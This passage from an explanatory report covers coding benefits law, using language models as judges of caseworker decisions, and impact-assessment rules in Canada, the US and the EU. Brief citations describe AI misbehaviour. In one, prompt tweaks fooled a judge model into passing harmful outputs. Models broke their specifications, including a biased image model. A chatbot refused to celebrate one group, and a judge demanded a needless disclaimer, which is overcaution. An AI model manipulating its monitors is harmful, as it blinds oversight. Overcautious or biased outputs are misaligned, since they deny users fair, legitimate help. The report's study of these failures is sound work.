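This is a good argument where an agency already calculates benefits by computer, because a programmer has made such choices anyway. Merigoux and colleagues interviewed staff at a French administration where lawyers wrote a specification and programmers turned it into code. The specification was often unclear, so programmers spent hours on the phone asking the lawyers what it meant. Catala's makers instead put a note in the code wherever the law is unclear and leave the choice to the user. Huttner, the project's lawyer, says in Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne University's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project* that the team also reported inconsistencies in the law to the authorities.

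But finding an ambiguity doesn't give the programmer the right to resolve it. *Catala*, an assessment by the law and computing research project COHUBICOL, warns that people who code the law usually lack the authority to determine what it means. Someone also has to update the code when courts reinterpret the law.

Resolving an ambiguity early can also do harm if lawmakers left it in on purpose. They often give officials discretion, the legal freedom to choose between outcomes in an individual case. One form is a hardship clause, which lets an official depart from a rule when its effect would be unreasonably harsh. If a programmer defined "unreasonably harsh" as a loss of more than 200 euros, the office could no longer help someone who would lose their home because of a 190-euro loss.

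Catala's manual urges caution about automating anything other than tax and benefit calculations. Huttner goes further and opposes turning law into code in principle. She makes an exception for calculations because nobody could work out the income tax of 65 million people by hand.

The benefits office could code the deadlines and amounts but leave "at risk of eviction" as a question for the caseworker, who would answer yes or no and record a reason. The software would then apply Rule 3 to the answer. *Machina Pauliana* describes a similar split for Dutch insolvency law, in which people write the rules in Catala and a language model uses past judgments to answer the open questions. The office could also have the caseworkers' answers reviewed by a model judge, a language model that compares a decision with a written standard. A solver can't review them because it treats every answer it receives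 as correct.

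## Using a language model to judge whether decisions respect public values

Rule 3 depends on a caseworker's answer about the risk of eviction. The benefits office could have a model judge check that answer against a written standard. A model judge is useful mainly because it can read free text. A coded rule can count the letters on file, but it can't assess whether they explain anything. A model judge can also read far more files than a person could. Caputo expects courts and legislatures to use AI to query large agency records at much lower cost. American federal agencies may need such help themselves, as their latest inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact".

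### How a model judge works

The office gives the model a written standard, the case file and instructions on how to answer. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on copyright law, names three features that make legal judging more reliable. The prompt should define the legal terms, divide the problem into smaller questions, and require a fixed set of verdicts with reasons. For Rule 3, the prompt might look like this:

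```
STANDARD
    an applicant is at risk of eviction if he or she will probably
    lose the home within 28 days without the benefit

QUESTIONS
    does anything in the file give a date for leaving the home?
    would the benefit be enough to prevent this?

ANSWER
    "at risk", "not at risk" or "unclear"
    quote the passage that decided the answer
```

Alternatively, the office could train a model on files that experienced caseworkers have already judged. This might capture their judgement better than a prompt does, but it would also capture their mistakes, and the office would have to retrain the model whenever the standard changed.

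Suppose an applicant rents a room without a written contract, and her application is missing only a payslip. She writes that the landlord will give the room to someone else on Monday unless she pays. The caseworker puts her aid payment on hold. The office checks this decision in two ways: with a coded rule that defines "at risk of eviction" as having a court order, and with the model judge.

| | Coded rule | Model judge |
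|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | A court order in the database | Any sign that she will probably lose her home within 28 days |
| What it finds | Nothing | Her letter about Monday |
| Is she at risk? | No | Yes |
| Verdict on holding the payment | Pass | Fail |

The model judge seems right here, because she could be homeless within days. But it has taken her letter at face value, and another applicant might make one up to get paid sooner. Model judges can be easy to mislead. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites an experiment in which simple changes to a prompt led a model to classify up to 100 per cent of harmful outputs as harmless. When the two checks disagree, a person should probably read the file.

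The quoted passage helps that person because they can look it up, but the rest of the judge's reasoning deserves less trust. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* reports that asking a model for reasons can bring its scores closer to people's, but that none of the studies it reviewed on this tested whether the model actually based its scores on those reasons.

### Comparing the judge with people

Before relying on the judge, the office should calibrate it, which means comparing its verdicts with those of people and adjusting the prompt. Suppose experienced caseworkers have judged 200 files, with these invented results:

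| | Caseworkers say at risk | Caseworkers say not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says at risk | 12 | 8 |
| Judge says not at risk | 8 | 172 |

The judge agrees with the caseworkers on 184 files, or 92 per cent. That sounds good, but a judge that always answered "not at risk" would agree on 90 per cent. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

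Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge and the caseworkers each classify 10 per cent of applicants as at risk, so they would agree by chance on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82 per cent of files. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.56, which is only moderate agreement. The judge also misses 8 of the 20 people at risk, whom Rule 3 is meant to protect. With only 20 such people in the sample, the true share it misses could be from about 20 to 60 per cent, so the office should add more files of people at risk.

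*BenGER* (2026) uses a similar method to grade answers to German legal exam problems. A model judge receives the problem, a reference solution and the answer, then scores ten aspects of the answer, such as whether it finds the relevant issues and applies the law to the facts. The paper compares the model's marks with those given by several people.

Language models have had mixed results when marking exams. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that a model's marks on an exam for Poland's procurement appeals body differed substantially from the human assessment. *GPBam* (2026) cites a more encouraging result from German exams, where pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks above that of the best single model by up to 0.15, measured on a version of kappa for marks.

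### Finding conflicts in the written standard

Even a good judge can't apply a standard that contradicts itself. A solver can find contradictions in coded rules, but finding them in a standard written in ordinary language requires another method. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, developed one for model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. The team included researchers from two such companies, Anthropic and Thinking Machines.

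The researchers started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models then wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. In one, a user wants a paragraph, without caveats, promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and the researchers had each answer scored from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. Of more than 300,000 requests, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 produced significant disagreement among most of them.

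Models from different companies may disagree because their makers want different things, so the more useful test covered five OpenAI models that share one published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged by majority vote whether the answers complied with it. All five models broke the specification in 1.1 per cent of randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1 per cent of those where they disagreed strongly. If five quite different answers all break the specification, it may not allow any acceptable answer. For example, it requires models to assume that users have good intentions but also to withhold dangerous information, and models sometimes cannot do both when a request has a plausible research purpose. All five models may also simply have behaved badly, so a person still has to read the cases.

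The judges often disagreed. Claude flagged 48.1 per cent of 5,000 answers as problematic, Gemini 36.5 per cent and o3 35.5 per cent. Any two of them agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of answers, and kappa for all three was 0.42. In one case, a user asked how a bank's loan algorithm works and a model gave a simplified educational example. Claude passed the answer, but o3 failed it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the specification rather than to mistakes. Replacing o3 with Claude as the judge could therefore raise an agency's failure rate by about a third, even if its decisions stayed the same.

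These judges are now old, but *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) found a similar problem when it gave different models the same written principles. The models agreed 82.8 per cent of the time on whether a principle applied. When they agreed that one applied, they agreed only 72.2 per cent of the time on which of two answers it favoured.

The conflicts a test finds depend on the values it starts with. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) takes 12 pairs of values from a psychological theory of human values, such as power against concern for everyone's welfare. ConflictScope, a 2025 tool, would suit an agency better because it generates conflicts from any set of values its user supplies.

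The benefits office could test its own standard this way. Suppose the standard requires letters to explain a flag fully without helping people commit fraud. A test case might involve an applicant who asks exactly which difference in earnings led to the flag. If the judges disagree about the reply, the office can clarify the standard before a real applicant asks.

### Repeating the test and changing the order

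A judge should also give the same verdict when it reads the same file again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6 per cent of a judge's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict. In a separate test, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25 per cent of cases. A majority vote needed 11 repetitions, on average, to have a 95 per cent chance of matching the result of all 50.

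Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and varied their order, so verdicts on clear cases would probably be more consistent. But the benefits office would need the judge mainly for unclear cases. The office could run the judge several times on each file and send the file to a person if the verdicts differed.

Repeating a judgment can't reveal a bias that is the same every time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language-model judges on about 541,000 judgments, most of them choices between two answers. The small model Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability, yet it favoured one position over the other about 69 per cent of the time. Larger models generally had less of this bias. All 21 judges had almost no preference for longer answers, a bias that earlier research had found to be a serious problem.

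Norman and colleagues also found that a judge's ranking depended heavily on the test. One test uses people's preferences between chatbot answers, and the other uses answers that are objectively right or wrong. The table shows kappa for four of the judges.

| Judge | People's preferences | Right or wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 |
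| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 |

An office that looked only at the first column might think GPT-4o almost as good as Claude Opus 4.6.

Gemini's raw agreement with people's preferences was 84.9 per cent, far above its kappa of 0.511. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for such gaps, can explain only part of this one. If chance agreement is one in three, as they assume, 84.9 per cent corresponds to a kappa of about 0.77. Their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, so the judges probably also had trouble recognising ties. The benefits office should therefore check how its judge uses "unclear". It should also check whether the verdict changes when the documents in a file are reordered.

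### Writing a more detailed standard

If judges disagree because the standard is vague, the office can make it more specific. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, did this for content moderation at the technology company Cisco. They replaced one-paragraph definitions with long documents that explain how to label borderline cases, including one on harassment with more than 300 lines. Several models use each document to label real conversations. When their labels differ, an AI system finds the unclear passage and drafts a correction for a person to approve.

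The long documents reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57. Berlin and Swanda also gave the same documents to three people and three models and counted how often each group was not unanimous about whether a user intended harm.

| Category | Not unanimous per 1,000 conversations: people | Not unanimous per 1,000 conversations: models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
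| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

People seemed to fall back on intuition instead of applying such a long document. This is a good argument for using a model as a judge, since a benefits office's rules can also be too long for a caseworker to remember. But three models can agree and still be wrong. Content moderation also differs from benefits work, where a caseworker may have to consider how several facts affect one person's life.

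A more detailed standard also removes some of the flexibility that made a model judge attractive. If the office writes a ruling for every kind of landlord's letter, the result is close to a coded rule. But the judge may give confident answers that hide the vagueness of a less detailed standard. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping. It gave an unqualified yes with a tidy explanation, but answered no when prompted differently.

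*Judge AI* (2026) argues that language models tend to apply rules more formalistically than human judges do, because they learn from the reasons judges publish rather than from how judges decide. It suggests using the models only where people accept that a rule applies mechanically. That would exclude most of the cases the benefits office wants a model to judge. However, the paper says its main conclusion would not apply to models trained with human feedback, which include most of today's chatbots.

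### What existing benchmarks measure

The benefits office might hope to choose a model by its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, looked for benchmarks that could guide such a choice for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. They drew their criteria from research on public administration:

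- The tasks form a process in which later steps depend on earlier ones.
- The tasks and data are realistic.
- The work is specific to the public sector.
- The results include the cost of running the agent.
- The results include a measure of fairness between groups.

None of the more than 1,300 papers met all five criteria. Cost appeared in 20.7 per cent of them and fairness in 1.9 per cent, but only one paper reported both. Only eight benchmarks tested a process specific to the public sector, in areas such as courts, climate finance, logistics and security. A benefits office would therefore have to build a test from its own files.

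The review itself used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, as a judge to classify the papers, and the researchers labelled 54 of them by hand to calibrate it. On a scale similar to kappa, the model's agreement with people was 1.00 for cost and 0.79 for public-sector relevance, but only 0.29 for whether the tasks formed a process. The model classified 27.3 per cent of the papers in the comparison as meeting that last criterion, while people put the figure at 8.8 per cent.

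Rystrøm and colleagues argue that the model's leniency strengthens their main finding, because a lenient judge would be unlikely to miss a benchmark that met every criterion. Their argument holds for processes and realism, but the model was stricter than people about public-sector relevance (15.2 against 23.5 per cent), so it may have missed some relevant benchmarks. Still, the shortage of benchmarks that meet every criterion is so large that a few more would hardly change the finding.

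### Neutrality as a condition of purchase in the United States

An agency that buys a language model also has to decide which values the model should respect. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump's order of July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

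In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) explained how to apply this in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which has two levels of disclosure.

| Level | What the vendor must provide |
|---|---|
| Minimum, for every language model | A policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles |
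| Enhanced, if the agency wants more | For example, training steps that affect accuracy, the standing instructions that guide the model's answers, the results and methods of bias tests, and changes made by a reseller |

A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract, and the order makes it pay for removing the model. An agency may ask for bias tests, such as pairs of matching prompts on political topics, but the guidance sets no indicator or passing threshold for neutrality.

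Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, also drafted a standard contract clause. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance, while the June draft required them to ensure compliance.

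The GSA issued the clause around the start of October, before formal rulemaking. Officials could use it immediately, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), while *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives 19 October as its effective date. Later that month, the Pentagon issued guidance on applying the two principles to its own purchases, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

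Supporters of the order can point to its examples of models that put a social aim before accuracy. One changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in images, and another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but did so for other groups. A government that relies on a model for facts has good reason to reject such behaviour. The order also leaves private customers free to buy what they like, lets vendors comply in different ways, and tells the budget office to avoid requiring sensitive technical data where practicable.

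Critics can reply that the order is itself not neutral, because it names only one ideology and counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI. Suppose a model reports that a flagging tool wrongly flags one ethnic group more often. Truth-seeking would require reporting the figures, but a vendor might worry that explaining them would violate neutrality. The budget office's version of the neutrality principle drops the words "such as DEI", which makes it more even-handed, but the order still contains them.

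Other objections concern enforcement. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Contractors worry more about having to guarantee something they can't control. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026) questioned whether the March draft was practical and enforceable. Jenner & Block note that a contractor may have to answer for an AI supplier that doesn't know it is supporting a federal contract. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies still objecting in August.

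A model judge would struggle to settle whether an answer is neutral. OpenAI's specification asks for an objective point of view, and Zhang and colleagues tested this with a question about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One answer stressed social equity and another stressed the market. Both were defensible, but neither met the requirement. Publishing a model's instructions seems more useful here than having another model judge its neutrality, because people of any political view can read the instructions and decide whether they object to them.

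### Letting the public write the standard

Some researchers want the public to write the standard instead of a president or a company. Wa Nkongolo discusses this idea as "Public Constitutional AI". Its supporters argue that AI systems increasingly act as authorities in public life, so their principles need democratic approval.

In the best-known trial, held in 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Roughly half of the ideas in the public's rules also appeared in the rules Anthropic had written itself. A model trained on the public's rules was less biased than one trained on Anthropic's, on a test covering nine social characteristics, and performed about as well in language and mathematics. This suggests that ordinary people can write usable rules without making the model worse.

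However, the organisers kept only statements with broad support, leaving out, for example, competing statements about whether the common good should come before individual liberty. A benefits office that did the same would get a standard that most people accept but that gives little guidance on the conflicts the office has to resolve. The office could instead give a citizens' assembly the files on which its judges disagree, such as the one about the woman who may lose her room on Monday, and add the assembly's rulings to the standard as examples.

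## Running the check in an agency and acting on what it finds

The benefits office now has coded rules, measures of equal treatment and a model judge with a written standard. It still has to decide when to run these checks and what to do after a failed check. It can run a check before it starts using its flagging tool, on each decision, or on the results of many decisions together.

| When the check runs | Example | What it can find | What it misses |
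|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | The office reruns the tool on last year's applications | Gaps between groups and contradictory rules, before anyone loses money | How caseworkers react to real flags |
| On each decision | The software blocks a payment hold if the log names no reviewer | A breach in one person's file, in time to put it right | Patterns that no single file reveals |
| On aggregated outcomes | The office compares false positive shares every quarter | Unequal treatment, and changes in the tool's behaviour | Differences in groups too small to measure |

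An agency needs all three checks. Amsterdam's Smart Check passed a fairness test on old applications but failed it in a live pilot, and a good average result doesn't help an applicant whose rent is late. The law in Canada, the United States and the European Union focuses mostly on the first check.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests. The duty covers systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and older ones that they have significantly changed. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to about 97 institutions, though not to the revenue agency. It also covers tools that only give an official a score or estimate the probability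 of fraud, so it would cover our office's tool even though a caseworker makes the decision.

The assessment is a questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points make up the raw score. The final score is:

- the raw score, if the department earns less than 80 per cent of the mitigation points
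- the raw score minus 15 per cent, if it earns 80 per cent or more.

The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level and therefore the department's duties. The duties below come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Score | Outside experts who review the system | Notice to the public | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
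|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None | None | Software may | No special approval |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one | Plain-language notice | Software may | No special approval |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one | Notice and published documentation | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two | Notice and published documentation | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

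Staff training also increases with the level. At Level I, a department only has to publish a general explanation of common results, while at the higher levels it must explain each refusal to the person concerned. The Secretariat has revised the directive since 2023, but according to the tool's page, peer review and human involvement still increase with the level.

Suppose the benefits office has a raw score of 90. That is 53 per cent of 169, so the system is at Level III and a person must make the final decision. If the office earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, it passes the 80 per cent mark and its score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent. The system is now at Level II, where software may decide alone. With 61 mitigation points it would have stayed at Level III, so one extra point, for better documentation for example, could remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision.

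Another weakness of the scoring is that departments must choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. On the risk questions, a department can therefore get a lower impact level by knowing less about its own system.

Departments also score themselves, although they have to publish the result. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool used in employment insurance work report a raw score of 30 under an older version of the questionnaire. This put the tool at Level I, so the department needed neither a peer review nor a public notice.

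The directive also requires departments to test for unintended bias before launch, monitor outcomes on a schedule and update the assessment when the system changes. But the 2023 text sets no maximum acceptable gap between groups, so each department has to decide what counts as a fail.

### Minimum practices in the United States

In the United States, Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, set rules for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. Vought heads the White House budget office, which later issued the separate neutrality requirement for language models. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, someone's access to government services. Agencies must follow seven practices:

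1. test the system before deployment
2. complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews
3. monitor the system for harm
4. train the people who operate it
5. provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
6. offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
7. collect feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year and report it to the budget office within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

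The American rules exempt small, temporary pilots if the chief AI officer certifies them, whereas Canada's directive applies to any pilot that affects real people. The American rules also exclude software that only follows rules written by people, which Canada includes if it replaces or assists someone's judgement. The Canadian scope seems better suited to benefits, because a badly written eligibility rule can do as much harm as a badly trained model.

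FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when the deadline passed. The news site contacted 28 agencies.

| Agency | What it had done |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Paused or ended uses that did not comply, according to a spokesperson |
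| Energy | Reclassified two uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, as not high-impact |
| NASA | Had not completed the independent review of its one high-impact use |
| State | Gave no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no update and did not reply |

FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The one it describes, at the Energy Department, was for a document search tool that the department did not classify as high-impact. Agencies may have had little need for waivers, since a system reclassified as not high-impact no longer has to meet the requirements. Reclassifying a general office assistant may well be correct. But agencies classify their own systems and would have to do the work of meeting the requirements, and almost everything known about compliance comes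 from them.

### Impact assessments in the European Union

The EU's AI Act takes a descriptive approach. Before a public body first uses a high-risk AI system, a category that includes systems for deciding who gets public benefits, it must assess the effects on fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, the assessment must describe:

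- the process in which the body will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The public body sends the result to a supervisory authority and updates it when circumstances change. The result has no score or pass mark, which avoids the sudden jumps of the Canadian system but leaves software little to check beyond whether each part is present.

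None of this is compulsory yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that introduced a flagging tool today could therefore run it unchanged for more than three and a half years without this assessment, although data protection law already applies.

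The delay is partly due to late technical standards for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, mentions only one finished standard, on quality management.

Public bodies may need the extra time. The EU's rights agency, FRA (2025), found that many people who work with high-risk AI do not know how to systematically assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights. It based this on 38 interviews in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*, so the finding shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

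The 2026 amendment also lets agencies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find or correct bias and no other data would do. They must protect the data and delete them afterwards. A lack of such data limited the British analysis of benefit advances. The amendment does not require European agencies to run the test.

### When a difference between groups means something

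Suppose the benefits office compares 800 men with 800 women. The tool wrongly flags 7.0 per cent of the men and 8.54 per cent of the women. The women's share is 22 per cent higher, the same relative difference as in Amsterdam's pilot of nearly 1,600 applications. The group sizes and the 7.0 per cent are invented.

Even a tool that treated both groups alike would rarely produce identical figures. The standard error measures how much the difference typically varies by chance:

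SE = √(0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 800 + 0.0854 × 0.9146 ÷ 800) = 0.0134, or 1.34 points

The difference of 1.54 points is about 1.15 standard errors. Researchers usually require at least 1.96, which corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If the tool treated men and women alike, chance would still produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time.

This doesn't show that the tool is fair. If it really did wrongly flag women 22 per cent more often, a test on 800 people per group would detect this only about 21 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this probability the power of the test, and often aim for 80 per cent. The number of people needed in each group is then:

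n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.07 × 0.93 + 0.0854 × 0.9146) ÷ 0.0154² ≈ 4,700

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The next table shows how long an office with 10,000 applicants a year would have to collect data to detect the same difference, assuming the smaller group does worse.

| Applicants a year in the smaller group | Applicants a year in the larger group | Time needed |
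|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 11 months |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 19 months |
| 200 | 9,800 | 13 years |

This kind of check therefore gives little protection to small agencies, or to small minorities in large ones. With groups of 2,000 and 8,000, a year's data would reliably reveal only gaps of about 2 points or more. The 1.0-point floor the office considered when comparing settings A, B and D is half that, so one year's result could easily put the tool on the wrong side of it.

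Checking more groups raises the risk of false alarms. Suppose the tool treats everyone alike and the office makes 20 independent comparisons, across age bands, nationalities and types of family, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent. If the office repeats the comparisons every month, it can expect about 12 false alarms a year, and staff may learn to ignore them. It could divide the 5 per cent risk among the 20 comparisons, allowing 0.25 per cent for each, but it would then need about 9,000 people per group to detect the difference between men and women.

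The office could choose three or four groups in advance for the formal test, and use the other comparisons only to decide which files to read. It could also pool its data with other offices that use the same tool, or across several years if the tool has not changed.

The software should be able to return "not enough data" as well as a pass or a fail. For the men and women above, it could report that the true difference probably lies between 1.1 points in the women's favour and 4.2 points against them. Someone who reads that is less likely to conclude that the system is fair when there is too little data to tell.

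The 5 per cent level is only a convention. Reading 50 files after a false alarm may take a few days, while missing a real bias could harm hundreds of people, so the office might reasonably accept more false alarms in return for more power. Checks on single decisions avoid the problem because they don't depend on how many applicants the office has. If Rule 2 requires payment within ten working days and the office took 15, it broke the rule.

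### From an alarm to an action

An alarm is useless if it goes to somebody who can't act on it. The office could divide its alarms like this:

| Alarm | Who receives it | What that person can do immediately | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a payment would break Rule 3, on the risk of eviction | A senior caseworker | Release the payment | The same day |
| A flag has no named reviewer | The team's manager | Cancel the flag or assign a reviewer | One working day |
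| The gap between groups exceeds its limit | The equal-treatment officer | Pause the tool and order a review of files | One week |

The equal-treatment officer should not report to the manager who runs the tool, because that manager may have a savings target. The office also needs a plan for pausing the tool, or it will hesitate to do so. During a pause, it could select applications at random. The American rules require agencies to plan how to discontinue a system that performs badly, and the European assessment must describe what the agency will do if a risk materialises.

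Somebody must be able to override the check, since its rules can be wrong too. Suppose the check requires the office to release a payment under Rule 3, but the senior caseworker has found that the eviction letter is a forgery. The caseworker should be able to hold the payment after recording the reason. For overrides of alarms about the whole tool, the office could copy the American conditions for waivers and require a written justification, a public summary and yearly renewal. Without an end date, a temporary exception can become permanent because nobody remembers to reconsider it.

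The log should let an outsider reconstruct what happened. For each alarm, it should record the tool's version and setting, the data the tool used, the rule that failed, who received the alarm and when, what that person decided, and why. It should also record cases in which an official disagreed with the tool and no alarm went off, because these may reveal a rule the office forgot to write.

### Where discretion has gone

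Overrides raise the older question of how much freedom officials should have. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. They have wide discretion but too many cases and too little time, so they develop routines for deciding whom to help first and whose story to believe. Lipsky argued that these routines together effectively become the policy that citizens experience. For example, even if a law promises help to everyone in need, whether an applicant gets it can depend on a caseworker making one more phone call.

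Mark Bovens, whose definition of accountability the office uses, and his colleague Stavros Zouridis argued in 2002 that computers were moving this discretion elsewhere. Their examples were student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands. They described three stages:

- In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet citizens and decide each case.
- In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials enter the facts into a computer, which guides or largely determines the decision.
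- In a system-level bureaucracy, the software handles routine cases from start to finish, and the staff mostly maintain the system, answer questions from the public or deal with complaints.

At the third stage, the people who design the system make the important choices. A programmer who defines "at risk of eviction" as having a court order makes a choice that a caseworker used to make, but makes it once for thousands of applicants. This can be fairer, because an applicant's accent or manners no longer matter. Mistakes are also harder to notice, because the designer never meets the people they affect.

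If a value-conformance check counts every departure from a rule as a failure, caseworkers will learn to avoid departures, including ones that a hardship clause allows. The software should therefore record "departure with a reason" as a separate result, and someone should read a sample of the reasons. If caseworkers keep departing from a rule for the same reason, the office should probably change the rule.

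### Whether reviewers correct the machine

Canada's Level III, the American practices and the European assessment all rely on people to catch the software's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it, could stop them from doing so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but notes that its strength varies with the task, the design of the screen and whether people are held accountable for the result.

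People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice.

Officials might treat a computer's advice no differently from a person's. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments conducted in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The participants in the third were civil servants. In all three, people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second, people more readily followed advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whatever its source. The civil servants did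 not show this pattern, perhaps because the recent childcare benefits scandal had made them wary.

Experiments can't reproduce a caseworker's queue of files, so field data matter more. From 2014, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Critics attributed this to the clerks' lack of time, fear of supervisors and belief that the computer was objective.

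Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, behaved quite differently. A tool there scores reports of possible neglect, and workers decide which ones to investigate. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that following the tool alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children, and that the workers reduced it to 9 per cent. This shows that reviewers can have a large effect, though it doesn't prove that each change was right for the child.

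The researcher Ben Green is more pessimistic. In 2022 he examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies may make things worse by making flawed tools look legitimate. The Allegheny results suggest that his conclusion is too general. But it is sensible to require, as he proposes, that agencies produce evidence that oversight works before relying on it, since nobody could tell from the written rules whether an office would turn out like Poland or like Allegheny.

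### What an override rate can show

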